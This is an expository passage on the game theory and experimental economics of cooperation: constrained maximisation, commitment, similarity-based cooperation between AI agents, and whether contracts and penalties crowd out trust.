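The calculation leaves out accidental exploitation, which Franssen (1994) adds in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*. This can happen when one constrained maximiser recognises another and cooperates, but the other fails to recognise her and defects. In the game used here, such accidents help constrained maximisers as a group, because the victim loses 1 while the other gains 2. If each recognises the other independently with probability 0.8, both succeed only 64 per cent of the time, but each gains 0.8 on average from the meeting.

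Franssen's main and more serious objection is that Gauthier's argument takes everyone else's disposition as given. It therefore applies to one rational person who enters a population of simple rule-followers. If the others are rational too, they are also choosing their dispositions, and r depends on what they choose.

If p = 0.64 and e = 0.2, and we ignore accidental exploitation, a player facing a constrained maximiser gets 1.64 by being one too and 1.4 by being a straightforward maximiser. Against a straightforward maximiser, a constrained maximiser gets 0.8 and a straightforward one gets 1. Each player does best by matching the other, so the choice of dispositions is a stag hunt. Rational players may all end up as constrained maximisers or all as straightforward ones. Franssen concludes that two rational actors will both become constrained maximisers only under very demanding assumptions.

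Gauthier's argument also favours a different disposition from the one he defends. Suppose that some people cooperate with everyone, including those who exploit them. A constrained maximiser cooperates with these people and gets 2. A player who cooperated with constrained maximisers but exploited unconditional cooperators would get 3 from the unconditional cooperators. She would do better than a constrained maximiser, unless her exploitation put constrained maximisers off dealing with her.

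Some game theorists object more basically that the idea is incoherent, because a rational player who prefers 3 to 2 must defect. Sugden replies that payoffs can record what a player would choose if the outcome depended on her alone, which leaves open how she should choose when it depends on two people. In his example, two footballers must decide at the same moment, one where to pass and the other where to run. If both choose right, they have an 11 per cent chance of scoring. If both choose left, they have a 10 per cent chance, and otherwise they have none. Each has reason to choose right only if the other will, so they can't settle the matter by asking "What should I do, given what he will do?", but they can by asking "What should we do?", because both choosing right gives them the best chance of scoring.

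Sugden sees constrained maximisation as a version of this "team reasoning". The comparison shows that the idea is coherent, but cooperation is harder in the prisoner's dilemma than in football. A footballer who expects his teammate to go right has every reason to go right himself, while a player in the prisoner's dilemma can still gain by defecting even if he expects the other player to cooperate.

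### Emotions that other people can read

In *Passions within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank proposed an explanation of how people can recognise a cooperative disposition in others well enough for it to benefit those who have it. He imagines two partners in a restaurant. The cook could take kickbacks from suppliers and the manager could falsify the accounts, each without the other finding out. Two purely calculating partners would both cheat, so neither would want to start the business. Two people who would feel bad about cheating can start it and prosper, as long as each can tell that the other would feel bad too.

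Frank argues that emotions such as guilt and anger act as commitment devices. If cheating a cooperator brings guilt that feels as bad as losing more than 1, defection is no longer worthwhile, even when nobody is watching. Anger makes a person retaliate even when she loses more than she recovers by doing so, which gives others reason not to provoke her. These emotions can attract partners only if they are visible and hard to fake. Frank points to signs that people control poorly, such as blushing, tone of voice and small facial movements. Keeping a promise without considering the gains from breaking it may also give others a clue to a person's disposition.

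Frank also explains why honest people have not driven out the dishonest. Judging character takes effort, and people stop making it once nearly everyone is honest. Suppose a cooperator can identify other cooperators with certainty and deal only with them, but checking reduces her payoff by 0.2, leaving her with 1.8. If she skips the check and cooperates with anyone, she gets 2r on average, where r is now the share of cooperators. Cooperators therefore do better by trusting everyone when r is above 0.9, which lets defectors prosper. Below 0.9, cooperators check, so defectors can deal only with one another and get 1. If the more successful type spreads, the population settles at around 90 per cent cooperators.

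Firms and AI agents don't give involuntary bodily signals such as blushing. A firm's partners can look at its record and its governing documents, but much of that record may reflect strategic cooperation rather than a cooperative disposition. An AI agent that communicates in text can easily imitate the words of an honest agent, so Frank's account would apply to it only if something other than its words revealed its disposition.

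### Evolution with visible and invisible preferences

Economists have also studied whether selection would produce cooperative preferences. In their models, people act on their preferences, but how well a preference spreads depends on the material payoffs it brings. Someone who hates cheating might turn down a payoff of 3 from cheating and accept 2 instead. Her preference can spread only if it changes how other people treat her.

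Whether selection favours cooperative preferences depends on whether others can observe them. Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo showed in 2001 that when nobody can observe anyone else's preferences, and people meet at random in a large population, selection tends to favour those who care only about their own material payoff. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2007 that if preferences are invisible, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection, whereas if preferences are visible, a stable outcome must be efficient, which rules out mutual defection.

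Dekel and his co-authors also found that even a tiny chance of observing preferences can upset an inefficient equilibrium. Suppose that nearly everyone defects, and that a few newcomers cooperate only when they recognise another newcomer. If they recognise each other 5 per cent of the time and never mistake anyone else for a newcomer, they get a payoff of 1 against the majority, the same as the majority get among themselves, and an average of 1.05 against one another, so they can spread from very small numbers.

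This looks far more hopeful than Gauthier's condition because the two models allow different kinds of error. In the model of Dekel and his co-authors, a player sees either the other's true preferences or nothing, so no one mistakes a defector for a friend (in Gauthier's terms, e is zero). Once such mistakes are possible, newcomers who make up 1 per cent of the population do worse than the majority unless they make them in fewer than about one in 2,000 meetings with defectors. When the newcomers become common, impostors also have more to gain by copying whatever sign the newcomers use. A cooperative disposition can survive even if others often fail to recognise it, but it is much more vulnerable to successful imitation.

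### A small chance of meeting a committed reciprocator

When the same players meet many times, a disposition can support cooperation even if it is rare. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) studies a game with a known last round. If each player is sure that the other is calculating, each knows that the other is sure of this, and so on, backward induction leads both to defect from the start. Kreps and colleagues then suppose that one player, whom we can call Ann, thinks there is a small probability t that her partner Ben can only play Tit for Tat.

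Suppose Ben is a calculating player. If he defects while Ann is cooperating, she learns that he isn't playing Tit for Tat. Backward induction then leads both to defect in every remaining round. Ben gains 1 from the defection but loses everything he could have earned while she was still unsure about him. So when many rounds remain, he does better by playing exactly as a Tit for Tat player would.

Ann has reason to cooperate even if she strongly suspects that Ben is pretending. She can cooperate until he first defects, and defect from then on. If he is committed to Tit for Tat, she gets 1 more in each of the n remaining rounds than she would from mutual defection. If he isn't, she loses at most 1 in total. Her expected gain is therefore at least tn − 1, where t is the probability that he is committed. With 200 rounds to go, her expected gain is at least 1 even if that probability is only 1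 per cent.

Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that depends on t but not on the length of the game. If the players also avoid any equilibrium when another is better for both of them, then with the payoffs used here neither defects while more than 3 + 8/t rounds remain. If t is 0.1, the limit is 83 rounds, so they cooperate for at least the first 917 rounds of a thousand-round game. If t is 0.01, the limit is 803 rounds. These limits are very cautious. Even if Ann were certain that Ben played Tit for Tat (t = 1), the formula would allow for defection in the last 11 rounds, although she would defect only in the last one.

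Cooperation can survive even if Ann knows that Ben is calculating, as long as Ben isn't sure that she knows. He then keeps pretending that he isn't calculating, in case she believes him. She acts as if she does, because that is better for her than ending their cooperation. Kreps and colleagues show that this can also happen with further layers of doubt about who knows what.

However, only some kinds of doubt about the other player support cooperation. Suppose Ann thinks that Ben may enjoy mutual cooperation so much that he prefers it to exploiting her, while everyone knows that Ann herself has ordinary payoffs. She will defect in the last round, so Ben has no reason to cooperate in it even if he does have that preference, and by backward induction both defect in every earlier round too. If each player thinks that the other may enjoy mutual cooperation, they can cooperate until near the end,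 but only if each expects the other to do so. A known habit of reciprocating therefore supports cooperation better here than a possible liking for it.

Andreoni and Miller tested the model experimentally in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted behaviour well. The model also provides one possible interpretation of the experiment by Reuben and Suetens described earlier. The few second movers who returned cooperation even in the last round look like committed reciprocators, and the larger group who stopped cooperating only in that round look like players imitating them.

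In their 1982 model, Kreps and colleagues don't explain why committed reciprocators would exist. Guttman offers an explanation in *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation* by letting Tit for Tat players and calculating players evolve together, so that players' doubt about whether they face a committed reciprocator arises from the actual mix of players in the population.

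### Acting on the disposition when defection pays

The arguments so far concern which dispositions benefit the agents who have them. Gauthier also claims that a constrained maximiser acts rationally when she cooperates, even though she would get more at that moment by defecting. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, distinguishes the claim that it is rational to acquire the disposition, because of the cooperation it brings, from the claim that it is rational to act on it once one has it. Many critics accept the first claim and reject the second.

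The philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983 shows the difficulty of intending to do something you will later have no reason to do. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable device will detect whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will be in your account tomorrow morning. You may keep it whether or not you drink. But once the afternoon comes, you will have no reason to drink, and you know this tonight. Kavka concluded that you therefore can't form the intention, however much you would gain by having it.

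A constrained maximiser faces much the same problem. She benefits because other people recognise her disposition and decide to cooperate with her. If she moves after her partner, he has already cooperated when she chooses. But if she can foresee that she will defect at that point, she doesn't have the disposition, and a good judge of character won't cooperate with her.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defends a way out that he calls resolute choice, and he relates it to Gauthier's theory in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*. A resolute person chooses the best plan as a whole and then carries it out because she chose it, even if she would choose differently starting afresh. She drinks the toxin, is ill for a day, and ends up a million dollars richer. A person who reconsiders at every step foresees that she won't drink and gets nothing, so the resolute person does better by her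 own standards. But this doesn't fully answer the critic, who can point out that by the afternoon the money is safe, so drinking brings only the illness.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that a rational person may have good reason to make herself act irrationally. In his example, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him insane, so threats and even torture no longer influence him, and the robber's best option is to flee. Taking the drug was rational, and ending its effects while the robber is still there would be irrational. But what the man does under its influence, such as begging the robber to go on hurting him, is still irrational. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality". If he is right, the benefits of being a constrained maximiser don't show that cooperating is rational when defecting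 would leave the agent better off.

Gauthier himself later changed his view, and by 2013 he no longer described rational cooperation as constrained maximisation.

Cooperation is possible on both Parfit's view and McClennen's, but it needs different support on each. If McClennen is right, a clear-headed agent can keep to her plan just by reasoning well, whereas if Parfit is right, something else has to stop her from abandoning it when she sees that defecting would benefit her. Guilt could do this for people, and training might do it for an AI agent, because it shapes the agent before the choice arises. But a disposition is useful to others only if the agent still has it when it has to act. If a developer lets others inspect an agent and then replaces it, the inspection has given them no more assurance than a promise would.

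### Agents that are similar or identical

Two copies of the same AI agent might not need a disposition to keep agreements at all. If they receive the same inputs and make the same choice, the only possible results are 2 each and 1 each, and each can reason that if it cooperates, the other will too. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate. Under evidential decision theory, an agent's own choice is evidence about what its copy will do, so the agent should cooperate. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of a choice matter, and the agent's choice doesn't cause its copy's, so the agent should defect even against a perfect copy.

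Most agents will resemble each other only partly. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) extends the reasoning to such cases. In the paper, b is the probability that, if one agent switches strategy, the other makes the same switch. If both are defecting, an agent that switches to cooperating expects 2b instead of 1, so it gains if b is above 1/2. If both are cooperating, an agent that switches to defecting gets 1 if the other follows and 3 if not, or 3 − 2b on average. This is less than the 2 it gets by cooperating if b is above 1/2. Above that level, mutual cooperation is the only outcome from which neither agent would want to switch.

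Kundu and colleagues offer this as a model of how language models reason, and doubt that it can settle how an ideally rational agent should choose. Someone who accepts causal decision theory will reject the step from "I would switch" to "so would the other". The guarantee also weakens as more agents take part. When all similarities are equal, the theorem guarantees that each agent's equilibrium payoff is below the best payoff from identical strategies by at most 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ of the payoff range, where n is the number of agents. With b at 0.9, this share is 10 per cent for two agents and about 65 per cent for eleven. In some games, however, including the public goods game that Kundu and colleagues study, a b above 1/2 is still enough for full cooperation.

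*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* avoids the philosophical dispute by analysing what the agents' owners should do. Each owner submits an agent with a threshold. The agent receives one number, a noisy measure of how much the two agents differ, and cooperates if that number is at or below its threshold. The owners choose independently, and neither needs to treat her choice as evidence about the other's.

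Suppose that the measure is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise spread evenly between 0 and 1. If both owners set a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate. If one owner lowers hers to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1. Her agent then cooperates only 80 per cent of the time, which saves her 0.2. But the other agent cooperates only 90 per cent of the time, which loses her 0.2 because its cooperation is worth 2 to her. She gains nothing overall, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, though only just. If cooperation were worth more than 2 to the recipient, she would lose by lowering her threshold.

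The form of the noise also matters. With bell-shaped noise and the payoffs used here, both owners must set the same threshold in equilibrium, and it can't be higher than the most likely noise value. Their agents then cooperate at most half the time, and each owner's payoff is at most 1.5. It is also still an equilibrium for both owners to submit agents that always defect.

The conditional commitments discussed earlier allow lopsided deals. Conditioning on similarity can allow them too, under some measures of difference. But it has an advantage when the measure treats both sides alike, rates exact copies as the most similar and meets a further technical condition. In games like this one, the best equilibrium then gives both owners the same payoff, because an owner who was getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's agent.

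Learning agents don't always find such an equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* also describes experiments in which two small neural networks learned a more complex version of the prisoner's dilemma by taking turns to adapt to each other. All 26 runs that began with random networks ended at or close to mutual defection. Defection is the best reply to an agent that doesn't yet respond to similarity, so neither network could gain by responding to similarity first. In another 28 runs, each network first trained to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents. In 26 of these, the pair reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was a little over halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation. The networks cooperated almost fully after the initial training, but became less cooperative once they began adapting to each other.

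Evidential reasoning about similarity also depends on timing. If one agent sends its cleaned file first and its near-copy sees the file before replying, the near-copy's own choice gives it no new evidence about what the first agent did, so the near-copy can take the clean file and send a sloppy one. The first agent can foresee this and has no reason to go first. A constrained maximiser in the second position would still send a clean file.

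## Whether explicit agreements make people calculate

A constrained maximiser doesn't ask what she would gain by defecting, but an explicit agreement may prompt her to. A written agreement usually defines what counts as a breach and often attaches a penalty. People may then weigh the penalty against the gain from defecting, or look for actions that fall just outside the definition.

Suppose two owners have been swapping datasets under an informal agreement, and each sends a clean file out of habit. They then sign a contract that sets a penalty of 0.5 for sending a sloppy file. The penalty reduces the gain from sloppiness from 1 to 0.5, so the contract should help. But an owner who had never thought about the gain may now notice it, and if the contract lists ten kinds of error, she may conclude that an eleventh is allowed.

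Weber, Kopelman and Messick, in *A Conceptual Review of Decision Making in Social Dilemmas*, suggest that people facing a social dilemma ask themselves, "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?" An agreement could change their answer by changing what kind of situation they think they are in.

### Cooperating without looking at the temptation

People are impressed by a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper, and wary of one who first asks how long it is. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) explains this with a model called the envelope game. In each round, player 1 receives an envelope containing the size of her temptation to defect, and can open it before choosing whether to cooperate. Player 2 sees whether she looked and what she did, then either ends the relationship or continues it. If player 2 continues it, another round follows with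 a fixed probability.

Suppose player 1 gets 1 for each round in which she cooperates, and the continuation probability is 0.8. A lasting relationship is then worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 to her. Defecting would give her 2 with probability 0.8 and 10 with probability 0.2.

If player 2 leaves only after a defection, player 1 can look in every envelope without losing anything. Eventually she will find a 10, which is more than the 5 she can expect from staying honest, and she will take it. Cooperation with looking is an equilibrium only if the relationship is worth at least as much as the largest temptation.

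If player 2 leaves as soon as player 1 looks, a player 1 who has looked might as well defect whatever she finds. Looking and defecting brings her 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 on average, which is less than the 5 the relationship is worth, so she does better to leave the envelope closed and cooperate. Cooperation without looking requires only that the relationship be worth at least the average temptation. With these numbers, it continues even if the rare temptation is as high as 17, whereas a player who could look without losing the relationship would defect for anything above 5.

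The model also requires that low temptations be more common than high ones, and that defection hurt player 2 so much that she would rather have no partner than one who cooperates only when the temptation is low. If she gains 1 from each act of cooperation in this example, she must lose more than 4 from each defection. She must also be able to tell whether player 1 looked. Hoffman and colleagues think that people often can, because someone who is weighing what they would give up by cooperating reacts more slowly and asks revealing questions. Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, reach a similar result without repetition, because a person who doesn't look is a more attractive partner in the first place.

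Hoffman and colleagues apply the model to prenuptial contracts, arguing that merely suggesting one can damage a relationship because it shows that the person is considering what they would give up by staying. But the suggestion reveals this only because couples can marry without a contract. If the law required every couple to sign one, signing would reveal nothing about either partner. People who negotiate a contract also consider the range of temptations they might face later, whereas the player in the envelope game loses trust by inspecting the temptation she faces now. A large enough penalty for breaking the contract could even make it pointless to inspect those later temptations as they arise.

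### Contracts that make a breakdown less costly

An agreement can also weaken cooperation between parties who were already calculating. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy 1993; journal version 1994) studies a firm that promises a worker a bonus for her real contribution. Both sides can judge this contribution but no court could verify it, so the firm pays only because it wants workers to keep trusting it. The firm can also write an enforceable contract on something measurable, such as output quantity, but this measure sometimes rewards effort that adds little value.

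The firm keeps its promise of a bonus if the bonus is no larger than the present value of the profits it would lose by breaking its word. It would lose less if it could still profit from the enforceable contract alone after workers stopped trusting it. The better the measure used in that contract, the less the firm needs workers' trust, and if the measure is close to perfect, no promise of a bonus is credible.

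The damage can be large. With the values Baker and colleagues use in one of their charts, the firm would earn about 0.063 per period if trust were complete. If no enforceable contract is possible, it can credibly promise a bonus somewhat smaller than the ideal one, and earns 0.056. If a fairly good measure then becomes available (with a distortion of 0.9 on the paper's scale), the firm can no longer make any credible promise. It earns only 0.024 from the enforceable contract, less than half of what it would earn if such contracts were impossible.

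A much worse measure, with a distortion of 4, has the opposite effect. No firm could make a profit from a contract based on it alone, so a firm that loses its workers' trust has to close. But combined with the promised bonus, the measure makes the relationship slightly more valuable. The firm then has more to lose, so it can credibly promise a larger bonus, and it earns 0.059.

The same thing can happen in the prisoner's dilemma used here. Let T be the lone defector's payoff and F the fallback payoff. Grim trigger then supports cooperation if

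δ ≥ (T − 2)/(T − F).

With T = 3 and F = 1, the threshold is 1/2. If a partial contract raises F, the payoff each player gets after cooperation breaks down, to 1.5 and changes nothing else, the threshold rises to 1/1.5 = 2/3, because the players have less to fear from a breakdown. If the contract also lowers T, the lone defector's payoff, to 2.5, the threshold returns to 1/2. Lowering T to 2.25 instead brings the threshold down to 1/3. A partial contract therefore weakens informal cooperation only if it softens a breakdown more than it reduces the temptation to defect.

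In this model, the parties compare costs and benefits from the start, and an agreement can change the result of that comparison without changing how they think. In practice, firms often combine the two kinds of incentive. Baker and colleagues describe Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment. It pays its workers by the piece, but in a typical year half of a worker's pay comes from a bonus based on management's judgement of qualities such as cooperation and dependability.

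### Fines at day-care centres

The best-known evidence that a penalty can backfire comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and their contract with parents specified no consequence for collecting children late. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late arrivals for four weeks, then introduced a fine at six randomly selected centres of 10 shekels (a little under three dollars) per child for parents who were ten or more minutes late. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so the fine was about the price of half an hour's care. After twelve weeks, the centres dropped the fine without explanation.

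| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals roughly doubled at the centres that introduced a fine and stayed high after the fine ended. Even then, parents arrived on time for about eight pick-ups in nine.

Gneezy and Rustichini explain the result mainly by what parents learned. Before the fine, a parent who was often late might have feared something worse, such as the centre refusing to keep her child. Once the centre announced a small fine, she had reason to believe this was the worst it would do. The gradual rise in lateness over several weeks fits this explanation, because parents could test whether anything else would happen. The explanation also fits the lack of improvement after the centres dropped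 the fine, since parents still knew what they had learned.

On this account, parents calculated both before and after the fine, which only corrected their estimate of the penalty for being late. Another explanation is that parents had thought of the teacher's extra time as a favour they shouldn't abuse, and the fine made them think of it as a service they could buy. Only the second explanation involves crowding out, in which a measure meant to support cooperation weakens people's willingness to cooperate. The counts of late parents can't distinguish between the two explanations.

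Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim that every fine has this effect, and suggest that a very large one would probably have stopped late arrivals altogether. The result also needs more support. In online surveys in 2020 that described the same situation, respondents expected a fine to make them late less often, and expected to return to their old habits once it ended. People may not act as they predict in a survey, but the responses give no sign that the fine changed respondents' sense of obligation.

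In *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation*, Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) had participants play managers in an industry whose members had agreed to reduce emissions. In two studies, participants cooperated less under a weak system of inspections and penalties than under no system at all. The second study found that participants tended to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one when penalties were in place, which may explain the drop in cooperation. This bears more directly than the day-care result on whether agreements make people calculate, because it includes evidence about how participants understood the choice.

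### Threats by a partner and threats by chance

A penalty might also reduce cooperation because people resent the person who threatens them with it. In *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism* (Fehr and Rockenbach, 2003), an investor and a trustee each received ten units of money. The investor could send some of hers to the trustee, and the experimenters tripled whatever she sent. She also named the amount she wanted back, and the trustee decided how much to return. In one version of the game, the investor could commit beforehand to fining the trustee four units, payable to the experimenters, if he returned less than she had asked for.

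Trustees returned 30.3 per cent of the tripled amount to investors who threatened the fine, and 47.6 per cent to those who could have threatened it but chose not to. When no fine was available, the average amount returned was between these two. Part of the gap therefore comes from trustees rewarding investors who visibly chose to trust them. Fehr and Rockenbach also found that threats that revealed greed almost destroyed cooperation, while threats that trustees considered fair left it intact.

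Houser, Xiao and colleagues (2005), in *When Punishment Fails*, point out that investors who threatened the fine had also sent less money, which could explain some of the difference. Their own experiment, with 532 people at an American university, separated the effect of the threat from the effect of the investor's choice to make it. In one treatment, investors chose whether to threaten a $4 fine. In the other, the experimenters drew envelopes in front of the trustees to decide who would face the fine, and the trustees knew the investors had no part in it. The main analysis covers requests for up to two-thirds of the tripled amount, the share that would give both players equal earnings.

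| Average share of the tripled amount returned | Threat of a fine | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| Investor asked for less than $8 | 43.4% | 26.0% |
| Investor asked for $8 or more | 22.0% | 29.5% |

When an investor asked for less than the fine, the threat increased returns. If she asked for $3, for example, a trustee who sent nothing would save $3 but pay a $4 fine. The threat was weak when she asked for much more, since a trustee who ignored a request for $20 would still be $16 better off after the fine. Average returns fell slightly under weak threats, which could have been due to chance, but the pattern of choices clearly changed. Trustees who faced no threat usually returned something, though less than the investor had asked for. Under a weak threat, their most common choice was to return nothing.

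Houser and colleagues found no detectable difference in trustees' choices between threats made by investors and threats assigned by chance. A weak penalty can therefore undermine cooperation even when there is nobody to resent for it. The researchers interpret the effect as a shift in people's thinking, from following a norm to maximising income. The results fit this interpretation well, although the experiment observed only the trustees' choices, not their thoughts.

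Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld found in 2006 that the effect of a restriction can depend on who imposes it. In their experiment, an agent with 120 points decided how many to give to a principal, who received two points for each one given. Before the agent decided, the principal could require a minimum. When the minimum the principal could require was 10, agents gave an average of 17.5 points to principals who imposed it and 23.0 to those who did not. Many agents said they saw the requirement as a sign of distrust. Agents gave more when the experimenters imposed the same minimum than when the principal did.

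The two experiments' results may be compatible because one used a fine and the other a minimum. People can pay a fine instead of complying, so it gives them something to calculate, whoever imposed it. A minimum doesn't offer that choice, and a purely selfish agent would give exactly 10 points whoever had set it. By imposing the minimum, the principal lost the generosity that some agents would otherwise have shown beyond it, and the agents' opinion of the principal matters for that generosity.

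### What people infer about one another

An agreement can affect trust even if everybody complies. In two laboratory experiments in 2002, Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan found that people who had cooperated under a binding contract tended to attribute their partner's cooperation to the contract, and trusted the partner less once the contract was no longer available. After a non-binding contract, they were more likely to credit the partner, so cooperation built trust. *Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations*, a review of research on sanctions in social dilemmas, likewise argues that sanctions undermine people's trust in one another's motives.

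This inference is often sensible. Under the contract described earlier, in which a defector pays her victim 2, everyone does best by cooperating, so a cooperative partner might be a straightforward maximiser or someone who would cooperate without the contract. But not knowing which matters only if the parties will some day have to deal with each other outside the contract.

Jillian Jordan, Moshe Hoffman, Martin Nowak and David Rand tested in 2016 whether people use uncalculating cooperation to win trust, as the envelope game implies. In their first experiment, participants could check exactly how much helping someone would cost them before deciding whether to help. An observer then decided how much money to trust them with. Participants were more likely to help without checking when the observer could see whether they had checked. Observers placed more trust in those who helped without checking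 than in those who checked and then helped, and the participants who hadn't checked did return more of the money. The second experiment, in which the researchers measured calculation by how long people took to decide, showed the same pattern.

These participants were partly trying to impress observers, since fewer of them left the cost unchecked when nobody could see. Yet those who left it unchecked were more trustworthy on average. Not calculating can therefore be a useful signal of trustworthiness even if people do it strategically. It is less clear that explicit agreements destroy this signal, because neither experiment included one.

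### Agreements and penalties that supported cooperation

There is at least as much evidence on the other side. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner had groups of eight people draw on a shared resource. Each person gained by taking more, but the group lost if everyone did. The amounts below are shares of the largest possible gain from the resource.

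| Conditions in the group | Share of possible gain | Share after fines and fees |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion and no penalties | 21% | no penalties |
| Penalties but no discussion | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion | 55% | no penalties |
| Repeated discussions | 73% | no penalties |
| One discussion, after which the group adopted penalties | 93% | 90% |

Groups that could punish members but had no discussion spent so much on punishment that they ended up worse off than groups with no penalties. Groups that talked did much better, even though nothing enforced their agreements. Groups that agreed on their own penalties did best and rarely had to use them. If explicit penalties generally led people to exploit whatever an agreement allowed, the groups that chose penalties should have done badly. But there were few of these groups, and they may already have been more cooperative than the others.

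A promise can help even when nobody can verify whether the other person kept it. Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg showed this in their 2006 paper *Promises and Partnership*. In their experiment, the first player decided whether to enter a partnership, and the second then chose whether to make a costly effort for the first player's benefit. The effort sometimes failed by bad luck, so a first player who got nothing couldn't be sure that the partner was to blame. Without messages, 20 of 45 second players chose to make the effort. When second players could first send a message in their own words, 28 of 42 did. Many used the message to promise to make the effort. Charness and Dufwenberg attribute the increase to the guilt people feel when they disappoint expectations they have raised.

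Non-binding promises should not change how a purely selfish player who moves second behaves. When they do work, it may be because they create an obligation without setting a penalty for breaking it. But pledges don't always help. *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* tested several mechanisms for international cooperation, including climate pledges, and found that voluntary agreements did not lower emissions.

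In a 2002 study, Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger surveyed managers who bought information services from outside suppliers. More customised contracts went together with more trust and open communication, and the combination was also associated with better performance. A detailed contract may have helped the parties trust each other by making clear what each expected. But parties who trust each other and expect to work together for years also have more reason to spend time on a detailed contract. A survey at a single point in time can't easily separate these explanations.

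Penalties also increase cooperation on average across laboratory experiments. In a 2011 meta-analysis of 187 results on rewards and penalties, Daniel Balliet, Laetitia Mulder and Paul Van Lange found that the average effect of penalties was 0.70 standard deviations, which is fairly large for social psychology. Balliet and Van Lange later combined 83 studies with 7,361 participants from 18 societies, and found that punishment did more for cooperation in societies with high trust. This is hard to reconcile with the view that penalties mainly replace trust. Research on conservation policy also counts against that view, since people felt guiltier about failing to cooperate, and disapproved more of others who failed to, when there was a formal system of penalties.

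These averages don't rule out crowding out. In many of the experiments, players could punish one another after seeing how others had acted, rather than writing a penalty into an agreement beforehand. Most also measured cooperation while penalties were available, whereas Malhotra and Murnighan found the damage after the contract was removed. The averages do show that penalties usually strengthen cooperation while they are in place, so cases where they backfire need a specific explanation.

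### Whether people cooperate more when they don't calculate

The argument against explicit agreements assumes that calculating makes people less cooperative. A much-cited 2012 study by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak seemed to support this, because people who had to decide quickly gave more to a common project than people who had to wait. Hoffman and colleagues treat this tendency as one of the facts their model could explain.

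In 2017, 21 laboratories jointly repeated the critical experiment. The original data showed a difference of 8.6 percentage points between people under time pressure and people who had to wait. The new experiments found almost no difference (−0.37 points). About two-thirds of the people under time pressure failed to answer in time. Leaving out everyone who broke the time limits brought back a difference of about 10 points, but this probably reflected which people managed to answer quickly. Cooperative people may decide faster even if deciding faster doesn't make people more cooperative.

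*Rethinking spontaneous giving* reports that extreme time pressure favours self-interested choices. This might be because people need a moment to recognise that an unfamiliar laboratory game resembles a situation in which they normally cooperate. Thinking can also help people see that cooperation benefits them. In *Nudging Cooperation in a Crowd Experiment*, almost nobody cooperated in the first round, although cooperation would have earned them the most. More people cooperated after a prompt to consider whether competing was the best strategy.

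What people think about also seems to affect how much they cooperate. *Manipulating attention facilitates cooperation* reports an experiment that tracked where people looked on a screen. Those who paid attention to the other player's payoffs cooperated more, and rearranging the payoffs changed both where people looked and how often they cooperated. A contract that describes the harm a breach would do to the other party might therefore have a different effect from one that states only the penalty, though none of these experiments tested this.

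People also respond to temptation when no agreement draws their attention to it. On the British television show *Golden Balls*, two contestants play a version of the prisoner's dilemma for a jackpot. Burton-Chellew and West (2012), in *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma*, found that contestants cooperated less when the stakes were larger. With a large jackpot in plain view, people will do a good deal of calculating even without a written penalty, so that calculation can't be attributed to the penalty.

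The failed replication doesn't undermine the envelope game. The game requires that an observer can use a person's failure to look as evidence of how she will behave, which is what Jordan and colleagues found. It doesn't require that hurrying someone, or hiding a price from her, would make her kinder. The case against explicit agreements does require a claim like this, and the support for it is weaker.

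### What separates the two sets of results

The size of the penalty relative to the gain explains more of the pattern than anything else. Suppose 100 people each exchange files once with a stranger, and sending a sloppy file gains the sender 1. Sixty people send clean files without calculating and forty calculate, so without a contract sixty files are clean. A contract with an expected penalty of 0.75 deters none of the forty, since they still gain 0.25 by sending a sloppy file. If the contract also leads twenty of the others to calculate, only forty files are clean. But if the expected penalty is above 1, all 100 people have reason to send clean files, whether or not they calculate.

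A weak penalty does less harm than this calculation suggests if people's gains from defecting differ, because it deters those who gain least. The calculation still shows why a weak penalty can be worse than either a strong one or none. Deterrence depends on the expected penalty, so even a large penalty is weak if few breaches are detected.

The evidence is less consistent on whether it matters who chose the penalty. It mattered to Falk and Kosfeld's agents and perhaps to Ostrom's groups, but Houser and colleagues detected no effect. People's attitude to whoever made a rule may most affect conduct that the rule doesn't cover. If so, parties who dislike an agreement could do exactly what it demands but stop doing each other any further favours. That would be a serious loss for AI developers, because an agreement between them can't name every danger in advance.

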